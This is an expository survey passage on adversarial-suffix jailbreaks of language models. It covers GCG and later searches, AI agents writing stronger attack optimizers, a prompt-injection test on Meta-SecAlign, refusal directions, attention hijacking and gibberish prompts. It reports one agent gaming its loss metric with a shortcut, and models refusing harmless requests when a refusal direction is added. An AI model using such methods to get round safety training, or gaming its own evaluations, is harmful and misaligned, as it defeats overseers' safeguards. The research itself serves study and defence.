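Zou and colleagues also tried GBDA and PEZ, two methods that optimize continuous quantities and then convert them to tokens. Neither method got a model to produce any target string exactly, and neither got more than 11% of requests answered on either model. The conversion is probably the weak point, since Zou and colleagues could easily break a model's safeguards by feeding it arbitrary vectors in place of tokens.

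How much GCG improved on AutoPrompt depends on the task and the model. AutoPrompt already got Vicuna to answer almost every request, so GCG could add little there. GCG's lead was larger for exact strings, where one wrong token counts as failure, and for Llama-2, which was harder to break. Vicuna had looked fairly robust in June, when Carlini and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 8%. In July, nearly every attempt on it succeeded, although the two teams set different tasks.

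On Llama-2, a single GCG suffix succeeded on 84% of requests not used in the search for it, while suffixes made specially for each request succeeded on 56%. One explanation is that the search for the shared suffix used up to 25 times as many model runs per round. Another is that gradients summed over many requests may be less noisy. But with AutoPrompt the shared suffix did worse than the individual ones, so neither explanation applies to every search. The 56% is higher than the 34.5% that Arditi and colleagues reported for GCG on the 7B Llama-2 model, but they used different requests and a different judge.

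### Newer models and better searches

Both of those models are now more than three years old. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three later models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% against Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded more often against GPT-OSS-20B, 12.3% of the time, when the requests were for harmful computer code.

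The success rate depended heavily on how replies were judged. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, Qwen's rate rose from 62.6% to 93.3%, so getting the model to stop refusing was evidently easier than getting harmful content out of it. They also tried a version of the search that sometimes accepts a worse swap to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate by the refusal-phrase count from 68.7% to 73.6%, but made no clear difference to the share of replies that GPT-4o classified as harmful.

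Tan and colleagues attribute the falling success rates to model size, and suggest that larger models give the search a more rugged landscape. Their data are not enough to establish this, because the three models come from three companies with different approaches to safety training, and the searches were short. Each search tried 20,000 candidates (100 a round for 200 rounds), less than a tenth of the original 256,000. Li and colleagues used a refined version of GCG that scored about 32,000 candidates. It succeeded 78.1% of the time on average across five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 88.7% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B, which came out in 2026. These models are several times larger than the two small ones that Tan and colleagues tested, so size alone is a poor predictor of success. The low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B may be due as much to the search as to the model.

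By 2026, researchers had published more than thirty variants of GCG and rival methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve on them. Each agent received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, along with a script that measured how low a new method could bring the loss with a fixed amount of computation. The agent then wrote a new search program, ran it, read the results and revised it, producing about a hundred versions. The agents did not write any attack text themselves.

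The main test of general skill used random sequences of ten tokens as targets, which rules out tricks that depend on the wording of an agreement. The two best optimizers came from agents running on Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. On new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, they reached average losses of 0.24 and 0.26. The strongest earlier method reached 2.45, even after a standard tuning program had run 100 trials on its settings. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input had room for more tokens than the target contained, so the agent put the target itself into the starting text, and the model only had to repeat it. The researchers left this version out of the comparison.

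They then tested the unchanged optimizers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it on attacks so that it would ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, such as a web page that a user asks it to summarize. Each test gave the model an ordinary user instruction and a separate piece of untrusted text containing a 20-token suffix. The suffix had to make the model print "Hacked". The best earlier method succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions, and the agents' best method succeeded on 100%. None of the agents had worked on this model or this kind of task.

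Printing one harmless word is very different from answering a dangerous request, and the model was specially trained in whose instructions to follow, not what to refuse. But the result shows that a model can withstand published searches quite well and still have suffixes that a better search finds every time, as Carlini and colleagues had argued from their puzzles. According to *Claudini*, most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings, and the few new ideas were mainly ways of escaping dead ends. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss during development was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, and 0.12 when it could draw on all 33 methods.

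## What the suffix changes inside the model

A GCG search can show that a suffix makes an agreeable opening likely, but not how a few meaningless tokens have this effect. Researchers have studied this in open models, where they can read every activation and change it while the model runs.

### The route from the request to the reply

A transformer computes an activation for each token and updates it layer by layer. In simplified form, each layer adds two vectors to the activation of token i:

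xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ) + MLP(xᵢ).

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention carries information from one token to another. Several attention heads work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds in a mixture of their information in those proportions.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it, including any sign of harm the model has computed there. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation of the last chat template token, which comes after the suffix. The suffix can therefore influence that first token only by changing what the template tokens take in through attention.

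The activations of these few tokens also seem to contain much of the model's assessment of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. Their activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than the activation of the last generated token did.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that they could switch refusal on and off by changing activations along one direction. To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

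r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful request) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless request).

They did this for every layer and every template token after the request, which gave many candidate vectors. They then tested the candidates on other requests. The refusal direction is the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

The first test removes the direction from every activation, at every layer and token:

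x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The model can then no longer represent anything along that direction. The second test adds r to the activations at a single layer.

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far fewer and write unsafe answers. When the direction was added, the models refused harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9 to 79.8.

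The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal. They found cones of directions that all do so, as well as separate directions that work independently of one another.

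Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes and refusals to answer questions that were too vague. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Yet adding any of them raised the refusal rate in nearly the same way, and which one was added mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. For harmful requests, the single direction is therefore a good measure of whether a model is about to refuse, even if it leaves out much of the underlying mechanism.

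### One suffix on a small model

Arditi and colleagues used this measure to study a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one as written, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. In each run, they recorded the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation of the last template token. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

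The similarity was very high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

To find the source of the refusal signal, they then projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally give most of their attention to the request. With the optimized suffix in place, their attention moved to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. The activations at the harmful words stayed the same.

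This account is based on one suffix and one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. They observed the shift in attention but did not reverse it to see whether the refusals came back.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found related changes in three larger models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built 1,036 directions much as the refusal direction was built, by comparing average activations on stories about a concept with those on stories about its opposite. They then added a suffix from Faster-GCG, the refined search of Li and colleagues, and measured along which directions the activations changed most at the last template token, just before the model starts its reply. In all three models, the activations moved towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets.

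To test whether these shifts mattered, they pushed the activations in the opposite direction. On Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score of the replies fell from 0.527 to 0.079, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing in random directions lowered it only to 0.377. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, while random directions barely changed it. The models still answered ordinary requests, refusing at most 0.6% of them on safety grounds.

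About a third of the improvement on Qwen3-8B could therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction, but the rest depends on the particular directions. The concept names call for more caution, because Scherbakov and colleagues warn that an activation can score highly on one direction by lying along a related one. They also compared the suffixed requests with bare requests, so some of the initial shift may come from adding any gibberish.

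### Harm without refusal

A weak refusal signal could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but does not refuse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by measuring a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template token after it. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly unrelated, so an input could activate one without the other.

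Three kinds of readable jailbreak affected the harmfulness and refusal directions differently. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, prompts that reworded the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. Once the model began to write its answer, signs of harm reappeared in its activations, strongly for the first two kinds and moderately for the third.

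Chua and colleagues did not test optimized suffixes. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, and Arditi and colleagues contrast this with the large drop they found in the refusal direction. If both results hold for the same models, suffixes work like the persona prompts, by stopping the representation of harmfulness from triggering refusal. But the two studies used different models and methods, and the refusal direction may not represent refusal alone.

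### Cutting and restoring the connection

Showing that the suffix works through attention requires interfering with that attention for many suffixes, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimizing each on a single request. They combined these suffixes with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

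The researchers took 1,000 of the successful prompts and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. An attention head computes a raw score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. The suffix stays in the prompt, but the blocked tokens receive no information directly from it at any layer.

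Blocking attention to the suffix from the template tokens, the few tokens between the user's message and the reply, made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking it from the reply's opening words made the attack fail only occasionally. The suffix therefore has most of its effect in the template tokens, before the reply begins.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to make failed attacks succeed. They paired each of 300 failed prompts with a successful prompt that made the same request but used a different suffix. As the model processed each failed prompt, they replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful run. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded, even though their suffixes were unchanged. Extending the replacement into the reply raised the success rate a little further, and most of that gain came from the first few tokens.

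The two experiments show that the information the template tokens receive is necessary for the attack and usually sufficient. The restoration test isolates the suffix's effect less well, because the replaced outputs also include information from the request and the rest of the prompt. Blocking attention removes only the suffix's contribution.

### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

A head's attention weights are an incomplete measure of influence, because a token with a large weight may contribute a small vector, or one that other contributions cancel. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured the contributions themselves. If Yᵢ is the vector that attention carries from token i to the last template token at a given layer, and Y is the sum of these vectors over all tokens, the dominance score of a group of tokens T is

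D(T) = (Σ_{i in T} Yᵢ) · Y / ‖Y‖².

The score is the group's share of the total vector Y, counting only the part of the group's vector that lies along Y. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1 because their vectors add up to Y and Y · Y = ‖Y‖².

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (−1, 1) and all the other tokens (2, 0). The total is (4, 2), which has a squared length of 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.7, the other tokens score 0.4, and the request scores −0.1. A negative score means a group's contribution points against the total.

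In one comparison, Ben-Tov and colleagues gave the model the same harmful request with a row of exclamation marks and with a GCG suffix. With the GCG suffix, the request's influence on the last template token began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. They then averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers for 30 requests, each with several kinds of suffix:

- random characters or words;
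- irrelevant sentences, such as a historical fact;
- instructions about formatting;
- forceful instructions to open the reply with something harmless, such as a greeting;
- a handwritten jailbreak that demands agreement and cooperation;
- 100 GCG suffixes.

The GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix, including the handwritten jailbreak. This suggests that they do not simply work as a garbled command to agree, since a clear command to agree had much lower dominance. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the effect hijacking.

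Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The first and last layers showed no such relationship. The pattern persisted when dominance was measured only on prompts that the model had refused, which suggests that dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

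A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained, so the researchers also tested the relationship directly by changing the search to favour suffixes that draw more attention from the template tokens. Each search still used one request. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 35.1% to 38.6%, a gain about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Weakening the strongest connections between the user's message and the template tokens had the opposite effect and can serve as a defence.

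A plausible reason for the link is that a suffix that outweighs the request has much the same effect whatever the request says. The dominance score cannot confirm this, because it measures how much the suffix contributes, not what that contribution represents. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave that question and the role of the MLPs open.

### Why the opening words decide so much

GCG optimizes the suffix only to produce the opening of a harmful answer, yet the model usually goes on to write the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, attribute this to safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

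Such an opening can make even a model without safety training seem safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had only initial training on text, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

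To see how far safety training reaches into a reply, Qi and colleagues gave each chat model and its base version the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every position k:

D_KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

Here x is the request and y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the answer so far. The quantity, called the KL divergence, is 0 when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat models predicted its continuation much as their base versions did. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

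They suggest that training does little to teach the model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start giving instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, which scores replies the model generates, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

How far into a response safety training suppresses unsafe tokens depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100.

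### Continuing what has begun

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why training changes the early tokens most. They start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it has begun. In its ideal form, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε:

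p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c.

Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. With a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the slope with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and a later word 99%, the slopes are −0.99 and −0.01, so training mostly changes the prediction of the first word. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The model learns to begin a refusal, then completes it because the base model already tended to stay consistent with earlier text. The same tendency leads it to continue a harmful answer if something else has started it.

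Real models are less consistent than the theorem assumes. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. At 0.5, the slope is still −0.5, so later tokens should produce a weaker but not negligible training signal. The theorem explains why safety training would concentrate on the opening, but overstates the extent of that concentration.

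Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether this habit is related to safety training. Kwon started each reply with "Sure, here is" and then blocked the next few tokens' attention to those words. The block raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the rate was about 1%. In the base version of the model, which had no trained refusals, blocking attention to the opening words reduced the share of harmful replies from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

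The base and chat versions depended on the supplied opening in the same way, so most of its effect comes from ordinary text prediction rather than from switching off a safety mechanism. Safety training mainly affected what the model did once the opening stopped influencing it. The chat version then shifted about eight times as much probability to refusal words as the base version did.

The reply's opening has to commit the model to the harmful task, not just express agreement. When Kwon began replies to harmful requests with "Sure, here is a poem about", none contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% of replies that began with "Sure, here is". This supports Zou and colleagues' decision to repeat the request in the target response.

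### More than a forced opening

Many suffixes seem to do more than make the model begin with "Sure, here is" and then continue consistently. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still made harmful answers more likely when the opening had already been written for the model. Among replies that already began with an agreement, those to prompts with GCG suffixes were harmful more often than those to prompts with a row of exclamation marks.

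They also repeated the blocking experiment with the agreement already in place. For most suffixes, cutting the template tokens off from the suffix still made more than 60% of the attacks fail, and blocking any other connection had less effect. This suggests that the template tokens need the suffix for more than producing the opening. When the reply was instead forced to start with a single token such as "Sure", a space or a punctuation mark, cutting the template tokens off from the suffix made nearly all the attacks fail.

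When the opening of a reply is supplied, the last template token no longer determines the first word, which is its only direct effect on the reply. The template tokens can still affect later words, because every token of the reply can attend to them. The suffix must therefore leave something in the template tokens' activations that keeps the model answering after the opening ends. A weakened refusal signal would fit the findings of Arditi and colleagues, although neither team traced the refusal direction through a reply with a supplied opening.

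## Whether the text is meaningless to the model

A defender of the no-exceptions claim can still reply that a working suffix is nonsense to people but means something to the model. Some suffixes do contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues found one with a rough instruction to repeat the first sentence, starting with "Sure", which is close to the behavior the search was optimizing for. GCG had built this fragment from an arbitrary starting string, with no preference for readable text. The researchers found no such instruction in other suffixes.

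A few readable words in a suffix could be a coincidence. To determine whether gibberish means something to a model, we need to know what that would require and what we would then expect to observe.

### Three readings of a working string

If the string is a coded message that the model can read and people cannot, the model should be able to translate it into ordinary words. Replacing one part of the string should change the matching part of the reply, and training a model on such strings should teach it about as much as training it on the plain-language versions.

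The more modest feature reading holds that the string contains patterns that often accompanied a certain kind of text in the training data, such as scraps of encyclopedia formatting. These patterns carry information but don't form a sentence or an instruction. If this reading is right, some tokens should relate to the topic, source or style of the output, and small changes should easily destroy the effect.

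If the string works by accident, it exploits a quirk in one set of weights. Its tokens should then have no intelligible relation to the output, and a model trained on the same data from a different random start should not respond to it. Transfer to other models is therefore evidence against the accident reading, and the strings themselves also provide evidence.

### Features and bugs in image classifiers

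The feature and accident readings come from a dispute about images. A program can alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier now takes the dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such alterations exploit real regularities in the data. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

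E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small alteration δ that an attacker can make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A faint texture that people never notice might predict "cat" very well and still be easy to erase or fake. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor the use of ears and tails over the texture.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one so that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still got 63.3% of unaltered photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations seemed to contain something that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

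Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, explained the relabelling result differently, as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a classifier on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still generalized to the original test set. The relabelling experiment may therefore have succeeded partly because the wrong labels contain information about the first classifier.

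Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced altered images that fit the accident reading. The search looked for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task from different random starts. These images fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Images from the standard method fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class. A classifier trained on the standard images got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right, and one trained on the non-transferring images got 2.5%, because it had mostly learned the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all such images to features. They also thought the result strengthened the link between features and transfer, since a new classifier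 learned nothing useful from images that did not transfer.

Some altered images exploit features and others are accidents, so each case has to be judged separately. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared how the two kinds respond to ordinary changes such as flipping, cropping and slight rotation. Standard altered images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label. Fragility is therefore a sign of an accident, although Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to lie on a spectrum. Searches limited to tiny alterations often ended in accidents, while searches with more room mostly exploited features. GCG can choose all 20 tokens freely, so by analogy it should mostly find features. The analogy is loose because pixel values can be adjusted gradually, whereas a token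 can only be replaced with a different one.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a reading between the code and feature readings. Fragile features may respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In text, the equivalent would be a piece of a word or a formatting mark.

### Strings that force a chosen sentence

*Talking Nonsense*, the study of gibberish prompts, found pieces of this kind. The researchers used GCG to build entire 20-token prompts, called LM Babel, and counted a prompt as successful only if the model produced the target sentence exactly. They used 800 targets, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. The four models they tested date from 2023.

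| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

In every model, the harmful strings were the easiest to force, although the developers had trained these models to avoid such text. The likely reason is their low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four groups, and when the researchers used random tokens as targets, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Short targets were also much easier than long ones. The table therefore shows that any protection from safety training was too weak to outweigh ordinary differences in how predictable the targets were, but it doesn't show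 that gibberish favours harmful output.

The prompts themselves had about the same perplexity as random tokens (11.7 against 11.6 on the researchers' scale, with 4.1 for natural prompts). A second measure did find some order in them. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about a token y when the token x before it is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log p(y|x).

It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimized prompts and 12.06 for natural ones. On this measure, the optimized prompts are about a fifth of the way from random to natural text. This is weak evidence that they have anything like a grammar, because the figure would also fall if the search used some tokens more often than others.

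Individual tokens are more informative. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though these words never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title", apparently because naming the source makes its typical sentences more likely. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, but prompts with more of these tokens were no more successful. Some failed prompts came close to their targets. One prompt, meant to produce a sentence about the last album of a Russian pop group, led Vicuna to write a very similar sentence about an album by a different Russian band.

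These cues favour the feature reading, and so does the fragility of the prompts. Removing or replacing a single token made over 70% of the successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail. This much fragility would suggest an accident by the standard that Crawford and colleagues apply to images, but that standard is harsh for text, because one token is a twentieth of the prompt and the reply had to match the target word for word. The album prompt would count as a complete failure even though the reply matched most of the target sentence.

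The researchers also compared the gibberish with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence. For Wikipedia sentences, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average loss per token of 0.60 after the gibberish and 1.90 after the instruction, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 15%. This result is hard to explain under the code reading, because a message in code should not work better than the same message in plain words. Vicuna-7B fit the code reading better, with a loss of 0.26 after the gibberish and 0.09 after the instruction.

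### Gibberish twins of ordinary prompts

Forcing one sentence is a narrow test. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that has the same effect as a readable prompt over the whole range of replies. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a candidate p by the KL divergence:

d(p*‖p) = E[log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)],

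where the average runs over replies that the model generates from p*. They sampled 100 replies to each original prompt and used GCG to find the prompt that made those replies most likely. For comparison, they showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt.

One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3, while the optimized twin, which included the gibberish "cation of stars efect", had a divergence of 4.4. This means that a typical reply to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely after the optimized twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's sensible question. These ratios are for whole replies of many tokens, so small differences at each token add up.

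The twins are closer to readable prompts than they look. The best ones came from searches that started with GPT-4's guess at the original prompt. They beat the guess itself on 92 of 100 prompts, compared with 54 for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. Many twins keep the important words, so the search had often garbled a readable prompt in a way that happened to work better on the model. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the twins easier to read but less faithful to the original.

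Melamed and colleagues expected a few keywords to determine the model's replies and the other tokens to have no effect. They tested this by replacing one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word. Replacing a token generally changed the replies more for the twins than for the original prompts, and very few tokens made no difference. Shuffling the tokens affected the twins less than the originals for the Pythia models, but more for Mistral.

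Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took a closer look at which tokens matter. They optimized ten-token prompts to make a model continue with a particular piece of text, then edited the prompts and checked whether the continuation stayed the same. Their main results are for 208 prompts on Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat training. They found four kinds of token:

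- The last token matters most. It usually leads naturally into the continuation, and almost any replacement ruins the effect.
- Prunable tokens can go without changing the continuation at all. About 73% of the prompts contained some, and many were digits, punctuation or bits of computer code. They are probably there only because the search had to fill ten places.
- Keywords have few working substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning, as when "Iran" replaces "Tehran".
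- Fillers have to be present, but hundreds of unrelated tokens may do equally well.

This partly contradicts Melamed and colleagues, who found that almost every token mattered to the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the difference to having tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements at each position, instead of one placeholder. The two teams also used different measures. Any shift in the model's probabilities affects the KL divergence, but the continuation can stay the same despite many small shifts.

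If the string works as a code, changing part of it should change the matching part of the reply. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" did change "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in those cases the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one only 59% of the time. Shuffling the tokens before the last one also destroyed the continuation, so the order of the tokens matters as well as which tokens are present.

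Ordinary English behaved in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues cut tokens from their original Wikipedia passages and could remove 61% of them, on average, before the model's continuation changed. The remaining text often read like a telegram. Here too, the last token mattered most, and shuffling the tokens severely disrupted the continuation. If a model uses only part of a normal sentence, a search can keep that part and fill the other positions with anything. The result looks like gibberish to people because they notice the missing grammar.

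None of these prompts had to overcome a refusal, and they ended immediately before the model's output. The last token before the output had the clearest meaning and the largest effect in these experiments. A suffix in a chat cannot supply that token, because the template's tokens come between the suffix and the reply.

### Strings that models can translate

The most direct test of the code reading is to ask a model for a translation. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, built this test into their search. For an original text S, they looked for the string that several models could best turn back into S:

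S′ = argmax_x Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t),

where M runs over the models and t over tasks such as translating the string into natural language. Each search started with the words of S in random order, mixed with special characters. The results look like broken web code with a few recognizable words in it. The version of a sentence about the share price of "GoldMine Inc." still contains the company's name and the figure of 20%.

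Duan and colleagues then gave models the gibberish followed by a question in plain English. One set of texts described invented people and things, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained simple arithmetic problems, whose answers depend on how the numbers relate to one another. The table shows average accuracy for five models that weren't used in the search.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
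|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized gibberish | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled-text control shows that a model can answer about half of the factual questions if the right words are present in any order, so that much of the success does not require a code. The search then added about 26 percentage points on each task, although its output looks no clearer to a person than the shuffled text. The search evidently made the relations between the words easier for the models to recover.

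They also finetuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions translated into gibberish. Against models tuned on the readable instructions, these models won 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would be a draw. Interpreting the gibberish as a code predicts this result, but controls with empty instructions show how much a model can learn from the answers alone. On a broad set of test questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either gibberish or readable instructions and 58.2% after training on empty ones. The gap was wider for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with gibberish instructions, 76.0% with readable ones and 63.1% with empty ones.

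Models seem to interpret "unnatural language" partly through the tokens it shares with the original text. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, the shared ones usually mattered most. Performance dropped significantly when they barred the search from using any of the original tokens, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The strings are closer to badly damaged English than to a private language. A person could also understand some of what they mean, though far less than the models do.

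### Topics and styles without a message

A string might also convey a topic or a style without making any statement. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric account of this kind in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They studied the racist trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found for GPT-2. They averaged the final-layer activations for the trigger and for several groups of sentences, then used a standard mapping technique to see which ones lay close together. The trigger fell among racist sentences, both those the search had used as targets and others it had never used. Sentences about climate change and other topics lay further away. On this account, a trigger works as a rough summary of the text it was optimized to produce.

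Two more triggers conveyed their subject but not reliably the intended position. The search had optimized one for claims that the Earth is flat and the other for opposition to vaccines. Both lay near sentences on either side of their topic, and GPT-2 sometimes responded to them by defending vaccines or a round Earth. Their closeness to these sentences is only weak evidence, because all three triggers contain a word or two about their topic, and an average over a handful of tokens would lean towards that topic anyway.

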